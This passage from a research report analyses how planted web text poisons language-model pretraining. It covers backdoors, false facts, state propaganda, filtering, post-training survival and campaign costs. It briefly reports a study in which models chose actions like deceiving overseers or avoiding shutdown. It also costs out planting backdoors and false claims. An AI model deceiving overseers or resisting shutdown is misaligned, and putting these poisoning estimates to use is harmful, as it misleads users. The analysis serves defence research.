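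The planted text was also repetitive. At roughly 50 tokens per example, 26,000 tokens would repeat each of the 40 examples about 13 times, and 52 million would repeat each about 26,000 times. This may be why the shift levels off, since a model has little left to learn from an answer it has seen thousands of times.

### Corpora that contradict themselves

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied competition more directly by putting each mathematics problem in a corpus with both a correct and a wrong solution, then testing which one a model favoured. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others they followed a consistent false rule, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

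Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer, which can be misleading. Suppose the wrong answer can take ten forms. A model that simply reproduces frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov avoided this by adding up the probabilities of every wrong answer the error generator could have produced:

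correct share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong answer))

A model that reproduced frequencies would score 50 percent. At 86 million parameters, the correct solutions scored 59 percent against random errors but only 49 percent against a consistent false rule. In further tests on models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, they scored 54 to 57 percent against random errors and 49 to 51 percent against a consistent false rule.

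Below 86 million parameters, Krestnikov's two main corpora gave conflicting results on whether models had any preference for correct answers over random errors, partly because the measure understates the scores of very small models. One consistent false rule did lose to the correct version, by about 56 to 44 at 86 million parameters. It altered only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why the result was different for this rule.

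The main result also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov took paragraphs from Wikipedia and made consistent substitutions in half of the training text, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models favoured the original version in 46 to 49 percent of comparisons.

Ordinary mistakes vary from one author to the next, which seems to help a model favour the correct answer, but when news is scripted, every newspaper carries the same account. If the result carries over from algebra to politics, models have no built-in tendency to reject a falsehood that a government tells consistently. Krestnikov does not claim this about commercial models.

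Krestnikov also varied the share of solutions that followed a consistent false rule. When that share was 60 percent, a model with 3.5 million parameters favoured the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. At 70 percent it did so in 85 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent in 90 percent. These figures exceed the false rule's share of the text because they count how often the model favoured the false solution, not how strongly.

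Random errors had less influence than their share of the text would predict. When the corpus contained two wrong solutions for every correct one, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 45 percent of the probability, although they were a third of the text. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solutions were a fifth of the text and got 36 percent of the probability.

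Invented facts behave much like the consistent false rules. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four models on conflicting versions of the same facts and tested them on 1,000 of the conflicts. The contradiction split the probability nearly equally between the two versions, which got 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, for example. Facts with only one version got between 0.60 and 0.66.

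All these models learned both versions during the same training. *Layer of Truth* tested models that already knew the right answer. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck. Some of the text gave a plausible false answer instead, such as a ball.

When half of this text was false, the models gave the false answer 27 to 33 percent of the time. Roughly another 30 percent of their answers matched neither version, so correct answers were still somewhat ahead. What the models had learned in their original pretraining presumably still counted in favour of the truth. (The paper's abstract, which says that making 50 to 100 percent of the text false flipped more than 55 percent of answers, overstates the effect at half.)

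The models' preferences also tended to stay much the same for long stretches of training and then move quickly towards the false answers. When all the text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. The paper gives this as about 100,000 tokens, but its listed setting of 1,024 tokens per step would make it about a million.

Part of the suddenness comes from how the researchers measured a preference:

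ΔLL = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

The researchers counted a fact as flipped once this measure fell below zero, so a small change in probability could register as a complete reversal. That cutoff doesn't as easily explain why the flip rate across all 52 facts also moved in steps. If large models behave this way, a model could pass a developer's tests even though slightly more planted text would change its answers.

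### How often a model has to see a fact

When nobody disputes a fact, the number of documents that mention it is a good guide to whether a model will know it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied OLMo-7B, a model whose training corpus is public. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mentioned both halves of each fact, such as France and Paris. The model's chance of recalling a fact rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this count (correlation 0.93), so going from 10 documents to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

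The researchers also looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model knew from those it did not. This cut-off was 108 documents in English, 370 in Russian, 502 in Chinese and 3,485 in Arabic. The cut-offs are not minimums, since OLMo correctly recalled 209 facts in Arabic that fell below the Arabic one. It had probably learned many of these from English text. The English cut-off falls within the range of 100 to 250 documents where Souly and colleagues' backdoor began to work, but the two studies measured such different things that this may be a coincidence.

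Larger models need less text to reach the same level of recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the details were real. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references roughly followed

quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ to the data. The formula accounted for 60 percent of the variation, so having more parameters can partly make up for having less text on a topic.

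*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) provides the best evidence that share matters even for undisputed facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed 320,000 invented biographies with ordinary web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters on the mixture. The model learned almost nothing about the invented people when the biographies made up 25 percent of the text or less, and accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30 percent. Training for longer did not help, and at 20 percent, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Similar thresholds appeared in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

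If the number of documents were all that mattered, 3,000 repetitions should have been plenty. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model can store only a limited amount, and training uses that capacity for whatever reduces the loss most. If a fact is too rare, using the capacity for something else reduces the loss more. In their experiments, the frequency a fact needed fell as the model's size, M, increased:

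threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^1.15

This may help explain why the number of planted documents has looked constant in other experiments. The number of times a fact must appear is the threshold frequency multiplied by the size of the corpus. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, as it did in Souly and colleagues' main experiment and in Graf and colleagues', the number needed is proportional to

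M × 1 / M^1.15 = 1 / M^0.15

which barely changes. A model 20 times larger would need a little over a third fewer occurrences. Gu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion themselves, and a threshold for memorising biographies may not apply to backdoors or opinions.

It also cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed hardly changed when they enlarged the corpus but not the model. This is probably because a backdoor is a single rule, which takes up little capacity, whereas the biographies contained five unrelated details for each person, 1.6 million in all. A propagandist with one message is probably closer to the backdoor case, while a government that wants to replace a whole national history needs a model to store far more.

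### Contested and uncontested claims

A simple calculation can bring these results together. Suppose f planted documents make a claim and c other documents give a different answer. Documents that mention the subject without taking a position count for neither side. The planted share is

s = f / (f + c)

and the number of planted documents needed to reach a given share is

f = cs / (1 − s)

This is the idealised fraction k/n, applied to claims instead of exact phrases. A model also needs some minimum amount of text before it learns anything, even when there is little competing text. For example, Souly and colleagues' result suggests a minimum of around 250 documents for a simple backdoor.

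| Competing documents (c) | Planted documents for a half share | Planted documents for a nine-tenths share | Share with 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | any number | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 180 | 93% |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 million | 0.05% |

When planted documents have no competing documents, as with a backdoor that uses an invented trigger, their share is always 100 percent, so only the minimum number of documents matters.

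A subject with only 20 competing documents, such as a minor village or a local official, is a data void. A nine-tenths share would take 180 planted documents, which is below the minimum, so somebody would still need to plant the minimum number. If journalists then published 500 articles on the subject, a nine-tenths share would take about 4,700 planted documents.

With 500,000 competing documents, 250 planted ones have little effect on what a model says. To have more, a government would need to publish on the scale of a national press and double its output each time the competing text doubled. Corpus saturation applies in this case, because what the model says depends on the share of planted documents rather than their number.

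A claim is therefore contested here when enough documents contradict it that outweighing them takes more than the minimum amount of planted text. The subject's fame and the claim's truth do not matter. The same claim about Turkmenistan's president may be contested in English and uncontested in Turkmen, as Waight and colleagues' idea of language exclusivity would predict. The general damage that Halder and colleagues measured also fits this definition, because every clean document counteracts the planted ones when the test is how well a model predicts ordinary text.

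A share can mislead if the total includes documents that don't address the question a user asks. Waight and colleagues found official wording in 3 to 24 percent of the Chinese documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, but many of the other documents may take no position on the user's question. Suppose that, of every 100 documents naming a leader, 24 give the official view of a policy, 16 contradict it and 60 do not discuss it. The official share of the documents that answer a question about the policy would be 24 out of 40, or 60 percent. Nobody has published a count limited to the documents that answer a given question.

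Such a count would also help to interpret the experiment on company preferences. Many web pages mention Boeing and Airbus, but probably few say which one a cargo airline should choose. If c was close to zero, the formula correctly predicts that the number of planted tokens would matter more than the planting rate. If c was large, the same number of planted tokens should have had much less effect in a corpus eleven times the size, unless the larger model happened to learn enough more from each example to offset the difference.

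### Where the formula may fail

The formula counts every planted document as fresh evidence, but many will be copies. Even original documents bring diminishing returns, since raising the planted share from half to nine-tenths on a contested subject takes nine times as many of them. Copies may add even less. In the company experiment, going from 2.6 million to 52 million planted tokens, all made from the same 40 examples, barely increased the shift.

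Documents may also differ in how much they influence a model. Krestnikov cites an earlier finding that models faced with conflicting information tend to follow the more formal and better-presented text. If each planted document counts as much as w competing ones, the share becomes

s = wf / (wf + c)

With w = 2, a government would need half as many documents. A news agency's formal prose could plausibly have that sort of advantage over forum posts, but independent newspapers write formally too.

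The formula also treats the competing documents as if they all gave the same answer. Suppose 40 planted articles give one account of an explosion, while 60 other pages give 60 different accounts. The planted account has a 40 percent share and each of the others has 1 percent, so a chatbot that gave its most likely answer would repeat the planted one. The differences among the other accounts would therefore help the propagandist, although differences among wrong answers usually help the truth. Independent reporters usually agree on the main facts, so the problem should be worst for rumours and for events that few of them have covered.

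*Layer of Truth* reports that well-known, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, the opposite of what the formula suggests. The original pretraining data presumably contained more correct text about well-known facts, which should have made them harder to change.

Model size is the largest uncertainty. Krestnikov's figures for unequal shares of a consistent false rule come from a model with 3.5 million parameters, and Graf and colleagues' largest model had 1.3 billion. Frequency may work differently in larger models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradicted what they had learned, such as a statement that the capital of Poland is London. In 17 of the models, the more often people write about a country, the more often the model kept to the capital it had memorised. The effect disappeared in two of the largest, Qwen3-14B and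 Qwen3-32B.

The researchers suggest that a model trained on enough text, 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's case, may store even rare facts securely. If so, a few documents might be enough to teach a large model an answer, whether they are honest or planted to mislead it. Alternatively, the researchers' measure of frequency, taken from general web and news text, may not have matched Qwen3's secret corpus.

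A single test at the end of training can also mislead. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, showed models a few obviously true and obviously false statements, then asked about surprising ones, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As pretraining continued, the models switched back and forth between judging by what is true and judging by what sounds true, though their scores on standard tests were steady. In another test, on simple arithmetic, a model with 32 billion parameters went from 81 percent accuracy to zero and back within about 40 billion tokens of training. Smaller models often kept giving the shallow answer throughout. An experiment that tests one small model once could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much planted text it would take to change a large one.

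## How much planted text survives filtering and later training

In most experiments on planted text, researchers add the text to the corpus themselves. A propagandist has to publish it and hope that a crawler saves it, that the developer's software keeps it, and that its effect outlasts post-training. Much of the text is lost before training, but the amount varies, often depending more on where the text appears than on what it claims. It is less clear how much of the effect is lost in post-training. Experiments on small models suggest that little remains, but tests of commercial models still find a slant.

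### The odds for a single comment

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the study of planted company preferences, also estimates an inclusion probability, the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in a training corpus. It has three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can add text to a page picked at random from a crawl. P(captured) is the chance that the text is still there after a crawler saves the page and software extracts the plain text. P(not filtered) is the chance that the extracted document passes the developer's filters. The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor covers only the cases that got through the earlier steps.

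Graf and colleagues worked this out for the comments that readers leave under articles and blog posts. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found them on 3.4 percent. To avoid spamming real websites, they used their own copies of the pages and replaced the comments with planted questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. Extraction kept 71.9 percent of these. The filters came from Dolma 3, an open corpus whose developers publish their tools, and passed 5.5 percent of the documents that remained. Multiplying the three gives

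0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent and does not explain the difference.)

The filters removed most of the planted comments that reached them. Simple rules passed 28.8 percent of the documents, a check for English passed 40.4 percent of those, and a model that scores quality passed 47.1 percent of what remained, or about 5.5 percent overall. Documents with their original comments did only slightly better, at 7.2 percent. The filters evidently responded to the whole page rather than to the planted comment, which was short and did little to change the result.

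A developer collecting text in Serbian or Turkmen would keep pages that the check for English removed, so the 0.13 percent figure is a poor guide to the small languages where planted text has the least competition.

The figure is the chance per page in the crawl, and 96.6 percent of those pages had no comment section. For a comment already on a page, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent. A government that publishes on its own news sites doesn't depend on comment sections, so the first factor is 1 for its articles.

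Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, where it makes up 0.067 percent. But to get that many, somebody would have to comment on every page with a comment section, and a 37-word comment is much shorter than an encyclopedia entry. The estimate also treats every comment section as open, while a separate count in the paper's appendix found that only 23 percent of pages with comments had a form usable without an account. Moderators and spam protection would stop some comments too. The calculation also uses one developer's filters, and the largest AI companies do not publish theirs.

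### Adverts and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues found that adverts do not work as a way to plant text in training data, even though an advertiser can buy space on thousands of sites at once. An advert usually loads separately from the page around it, so a crawler that saves only the page gets an empty slot. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93 percent were empty, and none contained a text advert.

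They then reloaded 10,000 pages with software that acts like a full browser, so that the adverts appeared. Most of the adverts sat in separate frames that text extraction could not read. About 6 percent of the slots yielded text, but it was Google's own suggested links and stray computer code. If one factor in the formula is practically zero, the inclusion probability is too, however many adverts somebody buys.

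Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on documents that had already passed the filters, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents. Random characters, the kind of text that teaches a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2 percent. In a third test, the planted text combined a trigger with an answer to a harmful request. The harmful content survived in 70 percent of documents, but the trigger in only 6.7 percent.

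These results make sense because a backdoor depends on an exact string of characters, while a claim can be reworded without losing its meaning. Rewriting should be a much better defence against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied than against propaganda. It would lower the inclusion probability of a claim in a comment from 0.13 to about 0.09 percent, and only if the developer discarded the original pages.

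### Pravda and RT in Common Crawl

The Pravda network owns its sites, so its text only has to get through crawling and filtering. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 report by DFRLab, covers the crawling step. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. The archive held 37 of the site's pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software had begun to rate the site as more valuable. Even so, the site itself was growing much faster than its page count in the archive.

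Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion pages, so 40,000 pages would equal about 0.002% of one release. They are most likely to matter in data voids, which are topics that few other pages cover.

Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media in FineWeb, a filtered dataset of web crawls since 2013. That is about 200 times as many as Pravda's English site had in the unfiltered archive. Even if half of the state media pages are repeats across crawls, the ratio is still about 100.

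DFRLab also tested whether such text reaches models. It gave the opening sentence of an article to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model from Meta, to see whether the model would continue with the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its pages, so DFRLab had to test older material.

In one test, DFRLab used an RT article from January 2023 that repeated a false Kremlin story about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. DFRLab then tested text from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from this site, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the text.

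DFRLab concludes that text in the archive does not necessarily end up in the training data. That is true, since Meta does its own filtering, but the failed test is weak evidence for it because models seldom reproduce text they have seen only a few times. The commercial models that Waight and colleagues tested completed only 3 to almost 10 percent of even the phrases most typical of state-coordinated media. Pages from Reliable Russian News could have passed Meta's filters and slightly changed the model without the model being able to reproduce any passage from them.

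The RT result is good evidence that the model trained on the article or copies of it. But a model that can recite an article when given its first sentence will not necessarily repeat the article's claims when someone asks about laboratories in Ukraine.

Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, was less successful. Common Crawl had saved many of its pages, but the ones DFRLab checked contained no article text because of how the firms had built their sites. Press releases on Glassbridge sites did survive, and Llama reproduced one from China's state broadcaster almost word for word. However, press releases go to so many sites that the model may have learned it elsewhere.

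DFRLab says the success of such efforts varies greatly, often by chance, which fits its evidence. Its prediction that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models is stronger than the evidence supports.

### State media after filtering

Ordinary state media appears in corpora that developers have already filtered. According to Li and colleagues, government-controlled outlets supply about 4.4 percent of the Arabic pages in FineWeb-2 and 4.7 percent of the Belarusian ones. (As with Uyghur, they count US-funded broadcasters as government-controlled.) In CulturaX, 1.65 percent of the Chinese documents come from China's government and court websites, compared with 0.04 percent from Wikipedia.

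More careful filtering might not change this much. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared four collections of mostly English pretraining text that developers had filtered in different ways. For eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they counted the documents that supported a position (S) and opposed it (O), and calculated

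stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

The four collections leaned the same way on every issue, with an average correlation of 0.96. The strength of the lean differed on some issues, including foreign policy and economic policy. Two of the four were training text for the same model, OLMo 3, and none was unfiltered, so the filters could all have favoured the same side. Still, the comparison suggests that tightening the usual quality checks alone probably won't change the political leaning of a corpus.

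### What is left after post-training

Graf and colleagues' base models favoured the planted company by up to about 20 points more than clean models of the same size did. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on ordinary conversations and safety examples, with nothing planted among them, and measured the preference again. Dividing the second shift by the first gives the share of the effect that remained:

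| Model size (parameters) | Planted text 0.001% of tokens | Planted text 0.01% of tokens | Planted text 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 60% | 58% | 40% |
| 150 million | 66% | 33% | 28% |
| 260 million | 65% | 19% | 25% |
| 709 million | 14% | 15% | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 21% | 18% | 14% |

At the highest planting rate, 40 percent of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15 percent in the two largest. At the lower rates, somewhat more remained, up to about a fifth in the largest model.

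The percentages for the larger models are unreliable because those models kept only about 1 to 3 points of their preference. The test had 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so one answer can shift the result by nearly 2 points. When the researchers removed the labels that marked the planted questions and answers as a conversation, the two largest models had almost no preference left after fine-tuning.

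Graf and colleagues do not explain why the larger models lost more. Larger models may learn more from each example in post-training, as they seem to in pretraining. Or the same fine-tuning settings may have disturbed the larger models more.

The same experiment suggests that a filter can remove most of the planted text and still leave most of its influence. In the largest model, planting 99 percent less text lowered the shift from 19.0 to 11.2 points before fine-tuning and from 2.6 to 2.3 points afterwards. But the planted text was repetitive, which probably exaggerates how much influence remains.

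An older experiment gave planted text better odds. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours in models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models and gave them preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. With 0.1 percent of the tokens planted, three of the four behaviours survived:

- producing gibberish after a trigger, in up to 100 percent of responses;
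- repeating a confidential prompt after a trigger;
- favouring one product over another, or a false fact over a true one, with no trigger at all.

The gibberish persisted even at 0.001 percent. The behaviour that did not survive was obeying harmful requests after a trigger.

The third behaviour is the one a propagandist would want, and it is close to what Graf and colleagues tested. Yet Zhang and colleagues found it at every model size, and it did not clearly fade in larger models. The amount of planted text does not seem to explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used about twice as much as Graf and colleagues' largest model received, but spread it over dozens of comparisons instead of a single pair of companies. The post-training data are a more likely reason. Graf and colleagues used a newer set of conversations, which may have taught the models to give more balanced answers when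 asked which of two companies is better.

### Post-training removes what it targets

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so the failure of the harmful-request backdoor suggests that later training can counter a planted behaviour when it targets that behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues found something similar in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 50 to 100 examples aimed at the planted behaviour greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it completely.

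In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1 percent invented articles, papers and stories about AI systems behaving either well or badly. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful, such as deceiving the people in charge or avoiding shutdown. Without the added text, a base model chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Adding the good examples lowered this to 9 percent, and adding the bad ones raised it to 51 percent.

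All the models then received the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the harmful action only 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model without added text. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the one without added text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that was already common in a model's training text. But other ways of adding the text did produce lasting bad effects, so this protection is unreliable. One percent of a corpus is also much more than most outsiders could hope to plant.

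The safety examples in their post-training mostly covered dangerous requests and abusive language, with little about deception or seeking power. That may be why so much of the good examples' effect lasted, since little in post-training dealt with the same situations. A political slant that no company has thought to correct could last for the same reason.

The method of post-training also matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They varied the mixture of the two parties' answers to give the copies partisan leanings of different strengths, then tried to remove those leanings. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every copy back to the middle. Preference training on an even mixture changed their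 leanings little, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to return to the middle. In some sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture restored the balance.

These leanings came from fine-tuning, and leanings from pretraining may be harder to remove. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a paper on when to introduce specialised data, cites two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues, which found that removing pretrained behaviour through post-training is harder than the reverse. Liu and colleagues also tested removal only on questions that the corrective training covered, and a developer who does not know which subjects the planted text is about cannot write balanced examples on them.

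### Why commercial models still show a slant

The commercial models that Waight and colleagues tested had been through their companies' full post-training, but still gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. This gap was wider in the more capable models, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models retained less of the planted preference.

The two teams measured different things, which explains much of this apparent conflict. Graf and colleagues compared each model with a clean model of the same size. GPT-4o has no clean version, and outsiders cannot test the model as it was before post-training, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of any original slant remained. The cross-language test records only how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much. Post-training could therefore have removed most of the slant and still left a gap as large as the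 one Waight and colleagues found.

The planted text was also very different. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short examples about one pair of companies, while official Chinese wording appears in millions of documents. Fine-tuning may easily overwrite one narrow habit but not what a model has learned as part of how people write about politics in Chinese. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

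Post-training may also contain too little text on a subject to undo what a model learned about it in pretraining. Ceron and colleagues classed about 5.4 percent of pretraining documents and 2.5 percent of post-training documents as politically engaged. In OLMo 3, the only model they could examine at every stage, the base model's political stances kept their direction through post-training. But the post-training text leaned the same way as the pretraining text, and more strongly, so the result does not show whether a slant would survive training that pushed against it.

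When post-training covers a subject, it can change a model quickly. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that models' stances changed early in fine-tuning, and that different sets of conversations gave them different values. That may be why scripted news had less effect on Llama 2 when the post-training was in Chinese instead of English.

A slant can also pass from the model that first learned it to later models. Liu and colleagues used models with partisan leanings to produce training text for smaller models, which picked up the leanings even though the text contained no explicit questions of opinion. A developer could therefore keep state media out of a new corpus and still bring in some of its slant through text written by an older model.

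## What each strategy costs

A language model can write thousands of articles for a few hundred dollars at most. Planting text is still expensive because much of it never reaches a corpus, somebody has to run the operation, and a company that gets caught may lose far more than it spent. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measures effort by the number of web pages an attacker would have to try. A rough price per page makes different threats comparable, but several prices are guesses and any total could be wrong by a factor of ten.

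### The formula and its inputs

The total has three parts:

total cost = (documents needed ÷ inclusion probability) × (writing + placing) + fixed costs + (chance of exposure × loss if exposed)

Dividing the number of documents needed by the probability that each one is included gives the number of attempts. For 250 documents at 0.13 percent, that is about 192,000, and Graf and colleagues allow for 100,000 to 1 million. Each attempt costs money whether or not the text survives, so a low inclusion probability is expensive. Fixed costs, such as the salary of whoever runs the operation, stay the same however much text there is.

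| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion probability, comment on someone else's page | 0.13% | Published estimate |
| Inclusion probability, page on the publisher's own site | 5% | Assumption |
| Length of a document | 1,680 tokens | Published average |
| Price of machine-written text | $20 per million tokens | Assumption |
| Writing one document | 3.4 cents | Length × price |
| Placing one document | 10 cents | Assumption |
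| Fixed costs | $100,000 | Assumption: roughly one skilled person for a year |

The document length comes from Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments. The 5 percent is a guess. Of pages with ordinary comments, 7.2 percent passed Graf and colleagues' filters, and the guess is a little lower to allow for pages that no crawler saves. The real figure probably differs greatly between sites and over time, as DFRLab's counts of Pravda pages in Common Crawl suggest. Prices for machine-written text vary a lot between models, and a cheap model would be good enough for most planted text.

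Exposure is left out of the first set of totals, because it depends so much on who is paying.

### Four cases

The number of documents needed comes from the model in the previous sections, where planted text on a subject must reach at least about 250 documents and also outweigh the text that contradicts it. The estimates assume 20 competing documents for the obscure subject, 500,000 for the contested one and 5,000 for one country's politics in its own language. In the last two cases, the goal is for planted text to make up half of the text that takes a position.

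| Case | Documents needed | Attempts | Writing and placing | Total with fixed costs | Total if inclusion is 10 times less likely | Total if inclusion is 10 times more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, placed in comments | 250 | 192,000 | $26,000 | $126,000 | $357,000 | $103,000 |
| False claim on an obscure subject | 250 | 5,000 | $670 | $101,000 | $107,000 | $100,000 |
| Contested subject in a major language | 500,000 | 10 million | $1.3 million | $1.4 million | $13.5 million | $234,000 |
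| One country's politics in its own language | 5,000 | 100,000 | $13,000 | $113,000 | $234,000 | $101,000 |

The inclusion probability matters most for the contested subject, where writing and placing make up 93 percent of the total cost. If inclusion becomes ten times less likely, the campaign costs about nine times as much. For the obscure subject, the same change adds 6 percent, because nearly all the money goes to the person running the operation. Anyone who already has such a person could plant the claim for less than a thousand dollars.

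The backdoor total may be far too low. Graf and colleagues measured their 0.13 percent inclusion rate with short, readable comments. Souly and colleagues' documents were many times longer and ended in hundreds of random tokens, so a quality filter should be much more likely to reject them. If inclusion were a hundred times less likely, writing and placing the documents would cost about $2.6 million. Graf and colleagues also treat a short comment as equal to one of the long documents. If a model needs the same 420,000 planted tokens however they are divided, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, which would take about 6.5 million attempts.

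But another error makes the estimate too high. Only about 6,500 of the 192,000 pages would have a comment section, and finding that a page has none should cost much less than 10 cents.

The weakest input in the estimate for the false claim is the minimum of 250 documents, which comes from experiments on backdoors. Even if a false claim needed ten times as many, writing and placing them would cost less than $7,000. Sustaining the claim is harder than introducing it, though. If journalists responded with 500 articles, a nine-tenths share would require roughly 4,700 documents, raising the cost of writing and placing from $670 to about $12,500.

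On the contested subject, raising the planted share from half of the text to nine-tenths would take nine times as many documents and cost about $12 million, assuming that the publisher has its own sites and the text survives duplicate removal. Someone who relied on comments would need 385 million attempts, at a cost of about $51 million, to reach even a half share. They could not reach nine-tenths in a single release of Common Crawl at any budget, because that would take 4.5 million planted documents. A release has about two billion pages, and if 0.13 percent of attempts succeed, trying every page would leave only about 2.6 million.

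Writing and placing enough articles costs a hundredth as much for the country with its own little-used language as for the contested subject, because there is a hundredth as much competing text. A government that can also silence critics can lower the cost further, since removing half of the critical articles halves the number it needs to place.

### Writing is now the cheap part

Most of the money goes to documents that never reach the corpus. On the publisher's own site, it takes 20 attempts to get one document in. Those attempts cost $2.67 in total, $2.00 for placing the documents and 67 cents for writing them. Writing the one that survives accounts for only 3.4 cents. In comments, it takes about 770 attempts, and each surviving document costs around $103.

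Placing a document costs more than writing it if the placement price is above 3.4 cents. The assumed price of 10 cents could be wrong, and an established publisher may pay almost nothing to add a page to its site. But even if placement were free, the loss of documents on the way to the corpus would still multiply the cost of writing by 20 or by 770. At any plausible prices, then, getting documents into the corpus costs more than writing them.

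Writing at this scale has only recently become cheap. If we also assume that a person would charge $50 per document, the 10 million pages for the contested subject would cost $500 million to write. A model could write them for about $340,000 at $20 per million tokens. At the rumoured fee of about eight US cents each, the fifty-cent party's estimated 448 million posts a year would have cost some $36 million. A model could write that many 50-token comments for about $450,000.

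A recent Israeli campaign shows how little effort the writing can take. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), citing an investigation by *The Guardian*, describes a supposed American research institute that published 124 reports about Israel between 6 and 14 August 2026. The reports came to more than 560,000 words, nearly 354,000 of them published in two days. The institute had no named researchers, no address and no apparent legal existence. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the reports through a program that detects machine-written text, which flagged 11 of them, according to Common Dreams, which republished the article. Such programs make mistakes, but the speed also suggests machine writing, since people rarely write that fast.

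At the assumed price, 560,000 words of finished text would cost about $15. Research and redrafting use more tokens than the final version, but even a hundred times as many would cost only $1,500. The reports also reused a lot of material. *The Guardian* found that one 2022 study of antisemitic comments on Facebook appeared 454 times across 88 of them.

The contract cost far more than that. The Jerusalem Post describes a $100,000 work order, dated 20 July, for the New York production company Piro to provide strategy, research, editing, production and distribution planning for Israel's Foreign Ministry. If this paid for all 124 reports, each one cost about $800. But Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* ties only "more than a dozen" of the articles to the $100,000 campaign, so each could have cost several thousand dollars. Responsible Statecraft puts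 Israel's payments to Piro at $900,000 in total, or about $7,300 a report if the money paid for nothing else. On any of these figures, the client paid almost entirely for people and services rather than for the text itself.

### What a government has paid for chatbot influence

Israel's contracts are unusually easy to study because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires firms that do political work in the United States for a foreign government to disclose their agreements. These contracts are a poor guide to what other governments pay, and operations that ignore the law don't disclose their prices.

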